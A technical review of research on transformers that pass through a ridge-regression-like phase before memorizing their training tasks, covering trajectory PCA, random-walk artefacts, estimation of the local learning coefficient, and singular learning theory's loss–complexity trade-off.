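The main results of Carroll and colleagues also come from a single training seed, with one set of initial weights and one list of task vectors. The nested pools make the models easier to compare, but they let an unusual draw affect many models at once. If the first few task vectors happened to lie close together, for instance, they would be in every model's pool and would matter most at small M. The jump between 46 and 64 tasks could look different with another seed.

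The team repeated the sweep with three smaller networks, all with 2 layers. One had a single attention head and 128 numbers per token, and the other two had 4 heads with 128 and 256 numbers per token, compared with 512 in the original. All three behaved much like the original. The critical time again increased with M wherever the detour occurred, though at different rates in different ranges of M, and the task diversity threshold was slightly lower in smaller networks. Because networks of different shapes cannot share the same initial weights, these repeats also make it somewhat less likely that the results are a fluke of initialisation. Repeated runs of the same network would still be needed to show how much the critical times vary by chance.

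Other teams have seen the same order of events in other networks. Turnbull and Simon trained 12-layer transformers on 256 Gaussian tasks, and the models approached ridge before memorizing. In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, models trained on a moderate number of regression tasks also began closer to the generalizing predictor and ended closer to the memorizing one.

The second of these papers also reports how the timing changes with the number of tasks, but for a different problem, in which a transformer sees a series of balls drawn from one of M urns and predicts the type of the next ball. The researchers recorded the training step at which the transformer's predictions were equally far from those of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The number of steps needed to reach this point grew faster than linearly with M.

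That result need not conflict with the rough proportion in the regression runs, because the two studies time different events. Out-of-distribution loss is lowest when a model starts to move away from ridge, while the halfway point comes later, when the model has moved much of the way to the memorizing solution. In the regression runs, this later movement seems to slow down as M grows. The model with 128 tasks started to move away from ridge at step 14,700 and ended close to dMMSE. The model with 256 tasks started at step 29,700 and was still between the two solutions 120,000 steps later.

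## Following the change in the model's predictions

The two test losses don't determine how a model handles its training tasks during the transient ridge-like phase. In principle, it could behave like ridge regression on new tasks but differently on the training tasks.

Carroll and colleagues therefore compared the predictions themselves, using a technique they call joint trajectory principal component analysis. Chemists introduced this kind of trajectory analysis in 1993 to study how proteins move, and neuroscientists later applied it to several recordings at once.

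### Principal component analysis

Principal component analysis (PCA) summarises data with too many dimensions to plot. *Why the simplest explanation isn't always the best* (Dyer and Kording, 2023) defines the first principal component as the direction along which the data vary most. The second is the direction at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variance, and so on.

Suppose that a network made only two predictions. Each checkpoint would then be a point on a plane, with the first prediction as its horizontal coordinate and the second as its vertical one. If the points formed a long, thin cloud along a diagonal, the first principal component would be that diagonal, and a point's position along it would nearly determine both predictions. The calculation is the same with thousands of predictions, and the first two components give the two-dimensional plot that keeps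 as much of the variance as possible.

### From predictions to paths

The team chose 512 test sequences from the root task, the only task that all the models' training pools share, and ran every checkpoint of every model on them. Each sequence has 16 positions, so a checkpoint produces 512 × 16 = 8,192 predictions, which together specify a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions.

In this space, the squared distance between two points is 8,192 times the mean squared difference between their predictions. So two checkpoints are close together if they make similar predictions, even if their weights differ.

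The 24 models have 2,203 checkpoints each, and stacking all the rows gives a matrix F with 52,872 rows (calculated). The team subtracted the mean of each column, so that the analysis describes variation around the average prediction, and computed the singular value decomposition

$$F = U \Lambda V^\top.$$

The columns of V are the principal components, ordered from most to least variance explained. The i-th component accounts for a share λᵢ² / Σⱼ λⱼ² of the total variance, where λᵢ is the i-th diagonal entry of Λ.

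Multiplying a checkpoint's row by the first two columns of V gives two coordinates. Connecting the points for successive checkpoints shows each training run as a path. All 24 paths start at the same point because all the models started from the same weights.

Finally, the team computed the predictions of ridge and of dMMSE for each pool on the same 512 sequences and plotted them in the same figure. These predictions were not in the matrix F, so they could not influence the choice of components.

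### What the paths look like

The first component follows each model's loss on the root task, as expected, because that loss is a squared distance in the 8,192-dimensional space between the model's row and the row of true labels. Every model reduces this loss, so movement towards the labels is the largest change the runs share. Carroll and colleagues also describe the first component as a measure of "development time", which advances quickly when a model is changing quickly and hardly at all when it is not.

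The second component follows the difference between dMMSE and ridge, the two ideal predictors. This difference is therefore one of the main ways the trained networks differ, and the team found it from the networks' outputs alone.

For small pools, the paths run directly to the point for dMMSE. As M grows, they bend further towards the point for ridge before turning back to dMMSE. This detour develops gradually with M and has no sudden onset. Above the task diversity threshold, the paths run directly to ridge and stay there.

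The two components together explain 27.5% of the variance. Projecting the paths onto them can only shorten distances, so a path that passes close to the ridge point in the plot could be far from it in one of the dimensions the plot leaves out. The team therefore also measured each model's distance from ridge and dMMSE using the full predictions. These distances confirm which models were close to ridge at their critical times and which were close to dMMSE at the end.

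Adding a third and fourth component makes the detour easier to see in one case, the model trained on 128 tasks. When plotted on the second and fourth components, its path turns sharply where it leaves the ridge-like solution. The paths from 16 test sequences already resemble those from 512. The three smaller networks produced very similar curves.

### Which positions drive the second component

Each of the 8,192 columns belongs to one position in one sequence, and each component gives every column a weight, called a loading. Carroll and colleagues averaged the size of the loadings over the 512 sequences, separately for each position k:

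$$A_{i,k} = \frac{1}{512}\sum_{b=1}^{512} \bigl|V_{16(b-1)+k,\;i}\bigr|.$$

A large value means that the predictions at position k contribute strongly to component i. For the second component, the largest values are at positions 3, 4 and 5.

This is because the model has seen two examples at position 3 and four at position 5, which is often enough for dMMSE to find the right task but too few for ridge. With n noiseless examples, ridge recovers only the part of the task vector that lies in the span of the inputs. On average it misses a share 1 − n/8 of the vector's squared length, which is 75% after two examples and 50% after four (calculated).

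A typical task vector has a squared length of 8. So once dMMSE has put nearly all its weight on the correct task, the mean squared difference between its predictions and ridge's is about 6 at position 3 and about 4 at position 5, compared with a noise variance of 0.125. These differences are calculated, ignoring the effect of noise on ridge. The difference is smaller at position 1 and at late positions.

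Positions 1 and 2 contribute most to the third component, possibly because they separate the smallest task pools from the others. With M = 1, dMMSE uses the correct task before any examples are given, and with a few tasks, one example is enough to identify the correct one. The later positions contribute most to the fourth component, almost the reverse of the pattern for the second component.

The averages use absolute values, so they show where a component gets its weight but not whether the predictions move up or down. They also come from one task vector, and another root task could shift the pattern slightly.

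### Curves that arise from drift alone

A path that bends one way and then back doesn't by itself show that the predictions changed direction, because PCA can produce the same shape from a random walk. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018) proved this in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*. They considered a point that starts at the origin and takes n independent random steps in a space with many more dimensions than steps.

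In such a space, independent steps are almost exactly at right angles to each other. The positions at two times then overlap only through the steps they share, and the overlap is the same for practically every random walk. PCA of the walk depends only on these overlaps, so its result is almost fixed in advance. At step t, the coordinate along the k-th component is proportional to

$$\cos\!\left(\frac{\pi k t}{n}\right),$$

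and that component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

The first coordinate therefore moves steadily from one end to the other, while the second moves out and comes back. If u = cos(πt/n), the second coordinate is proportional to 2u² − 1, so the path on the first two components is a parabola that turns halfway along. Other pairs of components give more elaborate loops. The parabola and the loops are all Lissajous curves.

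Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein simulated a random walk of 1,000 steps in 10,000 dimensions, and the results matched the formula very closely. They also analysed the weights of an image classifier during training and found that the variance was distributed over the principal components much as it is for a random walk with drift. Dyer and Kording describe a broader version of the problem in neuroscience, where PCA gives oscillating components for signals that merely change smoothly over time.

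The blog post *the purposeful drunkard* shows how easily the shape can mislead. A five-dimensional random walk looks random when plotted on its first two principal components, but a 500-dimensional one looks like a smooth arc that seems to head for a destination. The author had seen similar shapes in a sampling experiment and at first thought a hidden bias in the sampler caused them.

Some turn is nearly unavoidable in the PCA of a single run because the coordinates along two components are uncorrelated over the rows of the data. Two series that each move steadily in one direction are always correlated, so if the first coordinate moves steadily, the second has to turn at least once.

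Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that turning points in such plots need not be meaningful. They trust the turn in their own paths only because the out-of-distribution loss supports it. Each model's second coordinate turns at about the training step where this loss is lowest. The loss is computed without PCA and on different sequences, so a PCA artefact cannot have produced its minimum.

This is a good reply, and the joint analysis further supports it. The coordinates only have to be uncorrelated over the rows of all 24 models together, so any single run can take a straight path, as the models above the threshold do when they go to ridge and stay there. Drift alone would not easily explain why the turn depends on M.

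The reply is less convincing about what the turn means. A researcher commenting on *the purposeful drunkard* reports that, in several systems that develop in stages, the first component tracks time and the second turns near the midpoint of development. The commenter had only partly proved this and advises taking it "with a grain of salt". If the pattern holds generally, the second component could turn in the middle of any development that has a middle stage, whatever that stage is. The evidence that the middle stage here is ridge comes mainly from the distances measured on the full predictions, and also from the position of the ridge predictor.

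Another comment on the post proposes a permutation test, which shuffles the data many times and checks whether the components of the real data are stronger than those of the shuffled data. A pure random walk would easily pass this test, because shuffling also destroys the smoothness that causes the curves. Simulated random walks would be a fairer comparison.

The 27.5% figure doesn't help much either. The first two components contain about 80% of the variance of a single random walk, but only about 7% of the variance of 24 independent walks from a common starting point (calculated for evenly spaced checkpoints). The trained networks fall between these values, as expected of runs that share a starting point and part of their path.

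### Sensitivity to the choice of checkpoints

PCA weights every row equally, so a period of training with more checkpoints has more influence on the components. Carroll and colleagues repeated the analysis with only the logarithmically spaced checkpoints and with only those spaced 100 steps apart. The logarithmic set gave paths similar to those from the full set, while the evenly spaced set gave fairly different ones.

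The reason is probably that the two sets weight early training differently. Fewer than 1% of the checkpoints in the evenly spaced set come from the first 1,000 steps, compared with about 14% in the full set (calculated). Two-thirds of the evenly spaced checkpoints come from the last 100,000 steps, when most of the models with a detour had long since turned. Slow late changes then account for more of the variance and can replace the difference between dMMSE and ridge as the second component.

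That difference is therefore prominent partly because of how the team sampled the runs. The critical times don't have this weakness, since adding checkpoints late in training does not change the loss at earlier ones.

Centring the data is also optional. *Optimizer-Induced Low-Dimensional Drift and Transverse Dynamics in Transformer Training* (2026) argues against it when the rows are the weights of a single run, because uncentred PCA preserves the direction of movement away from the starting point. The choice matters less when comparing many runs, because centring subtracts the same row from every checkpoint and so doesn't change the distance between any two.

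### What the paths add to the loss curves

The loss curves show that a model comes close to ridge on new tasks and later moves away. The paths are useful mainly because they show that its predictions on sequences from a training task also move towards ridge and then back, so the model is not simply handling new tasks one way and familiar ones another. Plotting all the runs together also makes it easy to see that the paths bend more at larger M. Carroll and colleagues add that the second component shows a model's move towards dMMSE more sharply than the out-of-distribution loss does.

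The PCA paths are weaker evidence that the models approach ridge than the distances computed on the full predictions, because PCA requires choosing components and discards information. When researchers can write down both predictors, those distances and the two losses could support the main claims without PCA.

The method could be more useful where nobody knows the ideal predictors. *Structural Inference* (2025) applies it to a small language model, with a path for each dataset and a column for each attention head that records how the head responds to that dataset. PCA can still show that runs or datasets diverge, and when, but it cannot identify the solutions they approach. In the regression experiments, the team could interpret the second component because they had the formulas for ridge and dMMSE to compare it with.

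The paths also describe only outputs. Two networks with very different weights occupy the same point if they make the same 8,192 predictions, so a checkpoint's position does not indicate how complex a solution its weights encode.

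## The local learning coefficient and how it is estimated

The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a single number that measures how precisely training had to set a network's weights. The fewer nearby settings that would do almost as well, the more complex the solution. This lets researchers compare networks by their weights and not only by their predictions, and Carroll and colleagues use it to compare transformers that behave like ridge with transformers that behave like dMMSE.

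The local learning coefficient comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many settings of the weights give the same predictions. In 2001, Watanabe defined a learning coefficient for a whole model. In *The Local Learning Coefficient*, Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023) adapted it to the neighbourhood of a single trained network and showed how to estimate it for networks with millions of weights.

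### Measuring the volume of nearby solutions

Let w* be a setting of the weights at which the loss has a local minimum. The loss here is the average over the whole data distribution, not over one sample. Let V(ε) be the volume of the set of nearby weights whose loss exceeds the minimum by at most ε. This volume shrinks as the tolerance ε shrinks, and Watanabe found the form that the shrinking takes:

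$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\bigl(\log \tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\bigr)^{m-1}.$$

The exponent λ is the LLC, c is a positive constant, and m is a positive integer called the multiplicity. When m = 1, the logarithmic factor equals 1 and the volume is proportional to ε^λ.

In a network with one weight w and loss w², a tolerance of ε allows any w between −√ε and √ε. This range has length 2ε^(1/2), so the exponent λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the range has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. Lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.0001 cuts the range for w² from 0.2 to 0.02, but the range for w⁴ only from 0.63 to 0.2. If the loss doesn't depend on w, the range doesn't shrink and λ = 0.

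With a loss of 100w², the range is ten times narrower than for w² at every tolerance, but it shrinks at the same rate, so λ is still 1/2. The LLC therefore doesn't measure how steep the walls around a minimum are. For this reason Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, advise against picturing it as the breadth of a basin.

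Lau and colleagues also explain the LLC in terms of information. Halving a small tolerance divides the volume by 2 to the power λ, so specifying weights within the new tolerance takes about λ more bits.

### Why neural networks fall below half the parameter count

Suppose a model has d weights (D is still the dimension of the regression task) and its loss rises quadratically in every direction around the minimum. The low-loss region is then an ellipsoid with volume proportional to ε^(d/2), so λ = d/2. Statisticians call a model regular if different weights always give different predictions and every small change of the weights has a detectable effect to leading order. Every minimum of a regular model has an LLC of d/2.

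A direction is degenerate if the loss along it is flat, or flatter than a quadratic, and each such direction lowers the LLC. In Hoogland and colleagues' examples, a weight with a quadratic effect on the loss contributes 1/2, one with a quartic effect contributes 1/4, and one with no effect contributes 0. A loss of w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴ therefore has an LLC of 1, compared with 3/2 for three quadratic terms.

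Neural networks have many degenerate directions because their weights multiply one another. Suppose a network with two weights predicts w₁w₂x, where x has unit variance. If the correct coefficient is 1, the perfect solutions form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. The loss is zero everywhere on this curve, so λ is 1/2 and not 1. If the correct coefficient is 0, the loss is w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either weight is zero. At the origin λ is again 1/2, but now m = 2, and the volume shrinks like ε^(1/2) log(1/ε) (calculated).

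The effect grows with the size of the network. Deep linear networks, which multiply weight matrices with no nonlinear steps, are one of the few cases where mathematicians can compute learning coefficients exactly. Lau and colleagues evaluated Miki Aoyagi's formula for random networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers. The coefficient fell as the networks got deeper, even though the number of weights rose.

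### From volume to an average loss

Nobody can measure V(ε) directly in a space with 2.65 million dimensions, the number of weights in the main transformers of Carroll and colleagues. The estimator of Lau and colleagues instead samples many weights near w* and records how far their loss rises on average:

$$\hat\lambda(w^*) = n\beta\,\bigl(E[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\bigr).$$

Here ℓ_n is the average loss on n data points, and β is an inverse temperature, which sets how strongly the sampling favours low loss. The average E runs over weights drawn with probability density

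$$p(w) \propto \exp\!\Bigl(-n\beta\,\ell_n(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\,\|w - w^*\|^2\Bigr).$$

The first term in the exponent makes weights with high loss unlikely, and the second makes weights far from w* unlikely. The localization strength γ sets how quickly the probability falls with distance from w*.

A short calculation shows why the average rise in loss reveals the exponent. Ignore the localization term and let V(ε) be proportional to ε^λ. The amount of volume with a loss very close to u above the minimum is the derivative of V at u, which is proportional to u^(λ−1). Weighting it by exp(−nβu) gives an average rise of

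$$\frac{\int_0^\infty u^{\lambda}\,e^{-n\beta u}\,du}{\int_0^\infty u^{\lambda-1}\,e^{-n\beta u}\,du} = \frac{\lambda}{n\beta},$$

and multiplying by nβ leaves λ. At nβ = 30, for instance, the average rise is 1/60 for a loss of w² and 1/120 for w⁴, so the estimates are 1/2 and 1/4. Rescaling the loss changes neither result.

Lau and colleagues derive the estimator through a longer Bayesian argument, in which the best inverse temperature is β = 1/log n. Their argument relies on a conjecture that the estimate still approaches the LLC when a Gaussian pull towards w* replaces a strict boundary around w*. All their experiments suggest that it does for suitable values of γ.

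### Sampling with noisy gradient steps

To draw the weights, Lau and colleagues use stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), a sampling method that resembles ordinary training with added noise. A chain, which is one run of the sampler, works as follows:

1. Start at the trained weights w*.
2. Draw a random batch of m data points, and compute the loss ℓ_m on the batch and its gradient. Record the loss.
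3. Update the weights with step size η:

$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{\eta}{2}\Bigl(n\beta\,\nabla\ell_m(w) + \gamma\,(w - w^*)\Bigr) + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{noise} \sim N(0, \eta I).$$

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 several thousand times.
5. Discard the early losses, from before the chain has settled (the burn-in), and average the rest.
6. Subtract the loss at w* and multiply by nβ.

The gradient term moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise pushes them in random directions. Once these effects balance, the chain visits each region roughly in proportion to its probability under p(w). In a degenerate region, the noise seldom raises the loss much, so the average rise in loss and the resulting estimate are both small. Reusing the batch losses from step 2 avoids evaluating the full data set at every step.

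Carroll and colleagues, like Hoogland and colleagues, print the update without the minus sign in front of η. This must be a misprint, because without the sign the weights would move uphill and away from w*, and the chain would diverge.

### Settings for the regression transformers

Carroll and colleagues ran 8 chains of 4,000 steps for each estimate and discarded the first 2,500 steps of each chain, leaving 8 × 1,500 = 12,000 recorded losses. Hoogland and colleagues had earlier estimated LLCs for a much smaller regression transformer with somewhat different settings. They list two of these settings multiplied by the step size, so the table gives values calculated from those products.

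| | Carroll and colleagues | Hoogland and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in the network | 2.65 million | about 50,000 |
| Chains | 8 | 10 |
| Steps per chain | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Steps discarded | 2,500 | 1,000 |
| Batch size | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| nβ | 30 | about 67 (calculated) |
| Step size η | 0.00005 | 0.0003 |
| Localization γ | 0.01 | about 67 (calculated) |

To choose the step size and nβ, Carroll and colleagues tried a grid of values on a few training runs and checkpoints. For each nβ, they plotted the LLC estimate against the step size and looked for a plateau, where the estimate hardly changes. Chains don't settle in time if the steps are too small and become unstable if they are too large. Within the plateaus, they chose the largest nβ they could, to get closer to the theoretical value of n/log n, and then the largest step size, to keep the chains short. They used the same settings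 for every model so that the estimates would be comparable, and they describe the choice as a compromise.

The nβ value of 30 is far below the theoretical value of n/log n, which would be about 76,000 (calculated) for the 2²⁰ sequences that Hoogland and colleagues used for sampling. They explain that they also depart from the theoretical value because a large nβ requires tiny steps, the gradient then dominates the noise, and the chain needs larger batches and many more steps to explore.

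A low nβ also has a drawback, because the LLC is defined in the limit of very small tolerances. At nβ = 30, an estimate of 30 would mean that the sampled weights have an average loss 1.0 higher than the trained network's, which is eight times the noise variance of 0.125 (calculated). The estimate then describes a fairly wide region around the solution, where the volume may follow a different power of ε.

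The two papers' localization values differ by a factor of several thousand, if reported correctly. At γ = 0.01, the pull towards w* would undo only about 0.1% of a weight's displacement over a chain. A weight with no effect on the loss would typically drift about 0.45 from its trained value in 4,000 steps, but with the settings of Hoogland and colleagues the pull would hold it within about 0.12 (calculated). So the chains in the larger transformers stay local mainly because they are short.

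The choice of γ is partly a matter of judgement. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which tracks the LLC of small transformers as they learn to sort, sets γ so that the chain covers all of one minimum without reaching its neighbours. If γ is too small, a chain can escape to a better solution, and the estimate can even become negative. If γ is too large, the pull overwhelms the gradient and the estimate becomes less sensitive to the shape of the loss. Lau and colleagues recommend values between 1 and 10 when chains misbehave.

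### Did the chains settle?

To check the chains, Carroll and colleagues plotted the loss along each one, which should rise at first and then level off. It did for most chains, but for the final checkpoints of models trained on few tasks it had not levelled off. The researchers also used the Gelman–Rubin statistic, which compares separate chains and should be below 1.1 or 1.2.

The chains did worse on the Geweke diagnostic, which compares the average of the first 10% of the recorded losses with the average of the last 50%, relative to the uncertainty in both. A settled chain should give a value between −2 and 2, but most gave values well outside this range. Carroll and colleagues concluded that the test was too sensitive here, because tightly clustered losses make even a tiny drift look significant, and set its result aside.

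Instead, they computed the difference between the same two averages as a percentage of the overall average. It was below 1% for 16 of 25 checkpoints and below 2% for 22. The exceptions were the cases that also looked unsettled in the plots.

A percentage shows the size of an error better than a significance test does, but this one covers only the 1,500 recorded steps of each chain. A loss that rises by 1% over those steps might rise a good deal further over 50,000, the number Lau and colleagues used for linear networks with 100,000 weights or more. They warn that a slow upward slope can indicate a serious underestimate of the coefficient. Some drift is also expected when the pull towards w* is weak, because weights keep moving away in flat directions until they reach places where the loss is no longer flat.

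The problem is worst for models trained on few tasks, which also end close to dMMSE. If their losses were still rising when the chains stopped, their true LLCs are higher than the estimates. This matters when Carroll and colleagues compare the complexity of dMMSE and ridge.

### How far to trust the estimates

The strongest evidence for the method comes from deep linear networks, where Aoyagi's formula gives the correct value. Lau and colleagues generated between 54 and 100 random networks at each of six sizes, from about 1,000 to 100 million weights, and the estimates closely matched the theoretical values at every size. The estimates remained accurate when the team first had to find a minimum by training, as is necessary with a real network. However, the team retuned the sampler for each size, and some chains still failed numerically.

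*From Global to Local* (2025) later compared several samplers on linear networks with known LLCs, some of them with 100 million weights. The best estimates came from SGLD variants that adapt the step size for each weight, much as the Adam optimiser does in training. Neither regression study used such a variant.

*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) criticizes the approach itself, describing the localization term as ad hoc and pointing out that SGLD needs many passes over the data to settle. It proposes another estimate of local volume that needs only a few samples and also works far from a minimum. This estimate gives the volume at a chosen tolerance, which is slightly different from the LLC, which describes how the volume shrinks as the tolerance decreases.

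No theory gives the true LLC of a transformer, so estimates cannot be calibrated against it. Lau and colleagues faced the same problem with ResNet18, an image classifier, and interpreted only differences between runs that shared an architecture, a data set and sampler settings. Larger learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each gave lower LLCs and better accuracy on test images, although the training loss was near zero in most runs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of methods for examining the inside of networks, cites such results as evidence that the LLC can distinguish models with nearly the same loss.

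Even a perfect estimate of the LLC would depend on the architecture. Lau and colleagues show this with an artificial model, w⁸f₁ + (1 − w⁸)f₂, which has a single weight w between 0 and 1. Suppose f₁ is a simple function, such as copying the input, and f₂ is a random lookup table. The LLC is 1/2 at w = 1, where the model computes f₁, but only 1/16 at w = 0, where it computes f₂, because the output barely changes when w is near 0. The lookup table therefore has the lower LLC, although it is intuitively more complex. Lau and colleagues suspect that the LLC matches intuitive complexity better in real networks, but leave this as an open question.

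The ridge and dMMSE formulas therefore have no LLC, so Carroll and colleagues can estimate the LLC only for trained transformers that approximate one of them. The LLC also depends on the data distribution, which changes with M, so a difference in LLC between two of their models can come from the weights, the data or both.

### Following the LLC through training

Researchers can also estimate the LLC at many checkpoints and look for periods when it changes. This is a central method of developmental interpretability, which studies a network through the order in which its internal structures form. Estimating the LLC requires no prior knowledge of what the network will learn, whereas other measures of progress usually depend on already understanding the mechanism. When the LLC changes, however, researchers still have to find out what happened in the network at that point.

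Hoogland and colleagues applied the method to a 2-layer regression transformer that received a fresh Gaussian task for every sequence, which corresponds to unlimited M. They estimated the LLC at checkpoints across 500,000 training steps, using the same random noise each time to make the LLC curve smoother. They looked for plateaus, where the curve is briefly level on a logarithmic time scale, and treated each as a boundary between two stages.

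| Stage | Training steps | LLC | Main change in the transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LR1 | 0 to 1,000 | rises | learns to predict about zero for every input |
| LR2 | 1,000 to 40,000 | rises | learns to use the examples in the context |
| LR3 | 40,000 to 126,000 | falls | gets worse on unusually large inputs; many normalization weights go to zero |
| LR4 | 126,000 to 320,000 | falls | the same trends continue, and the loss of weights spreads to earlier layers |

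A fifth stage covers the remaining steps, and the team found no notable change in it. In the first stage, the model learned to predict zero, which is the best strategy for a model that ignores the examples, because the Gaussian tasks average to zero. Shortly after the first stage, the mean squared prediction fell to about 0.1, below the noise variance of 0.125.

The falling LLC in the third and fourth stages is harder to explain. The loss on typical sequences kept improving, so the transformer was getting more accurate and, as measured by the LLC, simpler. Over the same period, a large share of the weights in its final layer normalization, which rescales the internal signal before the output, shrank to zero. Weights in the output layer collapsed in a similar way, and the transformer's predictions came to depend on a handful of its internal dimensions.

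When a weight is zero, changing the weights it multiplies no longer affects the output, much as in the two-weight network at the origin. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this explains part of the fall in the local learning coefficient. Existing theories of how networks learn in stages mostly describe increases in complexity.

The transformer also became more specialised during these stages, although its training data contained every possible task. Its predictions got worse on sequences whose inputs had more than about three times the usual variance, while its predictions on ordinary sequences improved. A model trained on unlimited tasks can apparently still lose generality in other respects.

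The match between the LLC and the other changes is suggestive, but the evidence is a correlation in a few small networks. Similar stages appeared in runs with other random seeds, while statistics based on the second derivatives of the loss showed no such clear boundaries. In a small language model, the same procedure separated the learning of common word pairs from the later formation of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern seen earlier in the text. Hoogland and colleagues leave establishing a causal link to future work, and in a later version of the paper they replaced "Drives" in the title with "and".

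The definition also requires a local minimum, and most checkpoints during training are not at one. The estimator still gave stable results when the localization was strong enough. The training loss is not strictly a log likelihood either, because it scores overlapping parts of each sequence. Hoogland and colleagues tested a version that is a log likelihood, and the ranking of the checkpoints didn't change, though the estimate for the final checkpoint shifted.

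The late fall in the LLC is the main complication for studying transient ridge. It happened in a transformer trained on unlimited tasks, for which ridge is the optimal predictor throughout training, so the LLC of a ridge-like transformer depends on when it is measured. Carroll and colleagues found a similar late fall in all their models, whatever the number of tasks. For the larger task pools, the fall overlaps with the critical time, so a change in the LLC around then can't simply be attributed to a move from ridge to dMMSE.

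## The explanation from loss and complexity

dMMSE has a lower training loss than ridge, which explains why a network later leaves ridge. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal speculated that networks are biased towards simple solutions, which would explain why they approach ridge first. Carroll and colleagues combine these ideas, proposing that training balances accuracy against simplicity and that accuracy counts for more as training goes on. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* also attributes the effect to a trade-off between loss and complexity.

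Carroll and colleagues take the trade-off between loss and complexity from singular learning theory, where it is a theorem about Bayesian inference over a network's weights. In that theory, a solution's complexity is its local learning coefficient (LLC), the exponent that Lau and colleagues showed how to estimate.

### The free energy of a solution

This Bayesian inference concerns the weights, not the task in a context. It starts from a prior φ(w), a probability density over all settings of the weights, and updates it on n training examples. Let ℓ_n(w) be the average negative log-likelihood of those examples. The posterior probability of a region U of weights is then proportional to

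$$Z_n(U) = \int_U e^{-n\,\ell_n(w)}\,\varphi(w)\,dw.$$

The negative logarithm of this quantity is the region's free energy, F_n(U), so a region with low free energy has high probability. A region can have low free energy because it contains a few weights with very low loss or many weights with fairly low loss.

The LLC measures how plentiful the second kind is. Let u be the best setting in the region, with loss ℓ(u), and let the volume of weights within ε of that loss be cε^λ. Treating the prior as constant and the sample loss as equal to the true average loss, the integral becomes

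$$Z_n(U) \approx e^{-n\ell(u)} \int_0^\infty e^{-n\varepsilon}\, c\lambda\,\varepsilon^{\lambda-1}\, d\varepsilon = e^{-n\ell(u)}\, c\,\Gamma(\lambda+1)\, n^{-\lambda},$$

where Γ(λ + 1) is a number that does not depend on n. Taking the negative logarithm gives

$$F_n(U) \approx n\,\ell(u) + \lambda(u)\,\log n + \text{constant}.$$

Roughly, n examples are too few to distinguish weights whose losses differ by less than 1/n, and the volume of weights within that tolerance is proportional to n^(−λ). The loss term grows in proportion to n and the complexity term only in proportion to the natural logarithm of n, so the loss term eventually dominates.

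Watanabe proved a rigorous version with an additional term, −(m − 1) log log n, for a minimum of multiplicity m. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists its conditions. The loss must be a real-analytic function of the weights, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. The model must be able to represent the true data distribution exactly, and the log-likelihood ratio must satisfy a mild bound on its variance.

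### The crossing point

Write Δℓ for the amount by which ridge's loss exceeds that of dMMSE, and Δλ for the amount by which the LLC of dMMSE exceeds that of ridge. If the constants cancel, subtracting the two free energies gives the log-odds of ridge against dMMSE:

$$\log\frac{p_n(\text{ridge})}{p_n(\text{dMMSE})} \approx \Delta\lambda\,\log n - n\,\Delta\ell.$$

When Δλ is zero or negative, dMMSE is ahead at every n above 1. When it is positive and large compared with Δℓ, ridge is ahead until the two terms are equal, which happens at

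$$\frac{n}{\log n} = \frac{\Delta\lambda}{\Delta\ell}.$$

(A second solution sits just above n = 1, where the approximation means nothing.)

If Δλ is 20 and Δℓ is 0.01, the right-hand side is 2,000, and n = 19,800 satisfies the equation, since log 19,800 is 9.89 and 2,000 × 9.89 is about 19,800. With a loss gap of 0.001, the crossing moves to about n = 248,000. The tenfold smaller gap delays the switch by a factor of 12.5 rather than 10 because the logarithm also grows. The table gives the calculated log-odds for both cases.

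| Examples n | Log-odds of ridge, loss gap 0.01 | Log-odds of ridge, loss gap 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 128 | 137 |
| 10,000 | 84 | 174 |
| 19,800 | 0 | 178 |
| 100,000 | −770 | 130 |
| 248,000 | −2,232 | 0 |
| 1,000,000 | −9,724 | −724 |

A Bayesian learner would move from one solution to the other within a few percent of the crossing point. In the case with the larger gap, the calculated odds are about 1,100 to 1 for ridge at n = 19,000 and about 1,500 to 1 against it at n = 20,600.

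### Squared error is not a log-likelihood

The free energy formula requires ℓ to be a negative log-likelihood, but the transformers were trained on mean squared error. The usual way to connect the two is to treat each prediction f as the mean of a Gaussian with fixed variance s². The negative log-likelihood of a label y is then (f − y)²/(2s²) plus a constant.

Dividing the loss by 2s² leaves the LLC unchanged but moves the crossing. With s² equal to the noise variance of 0.125, a squared-error gap of 0.01 becomes a log-likelihood gap of 0.04 per label, and the crossing in the example falls from 19,800 to about 4,200. If each of the 16 labels in a sequence counts as an observation, the gap is 0.64 per sequence and the crossing comes at about 160 sequences (calculated). The conversion preserves the direction of the trade-off, but the value of n at the crossing depends on the choice of s² and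 on what counts as one example.

A fixed variance also violates one of the theorem's conditions. Even dMMSE is very uncertain about the next label early in a context, but late in the context its only remaining uncertainty comes from the noise. A Gaussian model with the same variance at every position cannot represent this change in uncertainty exactly, however good its predictions are.

### Predictions for few, some and many tasks

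Carroll and colleagues use the formula qualitatively. They expect the loss gap between ridge and dMMSE to shrink as M grows, because dMMSE converges to ridge. They also expect the LLC of dMMSE to grow with M. This is plausible because a network that implements dMMSE has to encode the coefficients of all M tasks (8M numbers in eight dimensions, or 1,024 at M = 128), while a network that implements ridge does not.

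| Task diversity | Loss of dMMSE relative to ridge | LLC of dMMSE relative to ridge | Predicted course of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | much lower | lower | straight to dMMSE |
| Intermediate | lower | higher | towards ridge, then to dMMSE, with a later turn for larger M |
| High | slightly lower | much higher | to ridge, with no departure before training ends |

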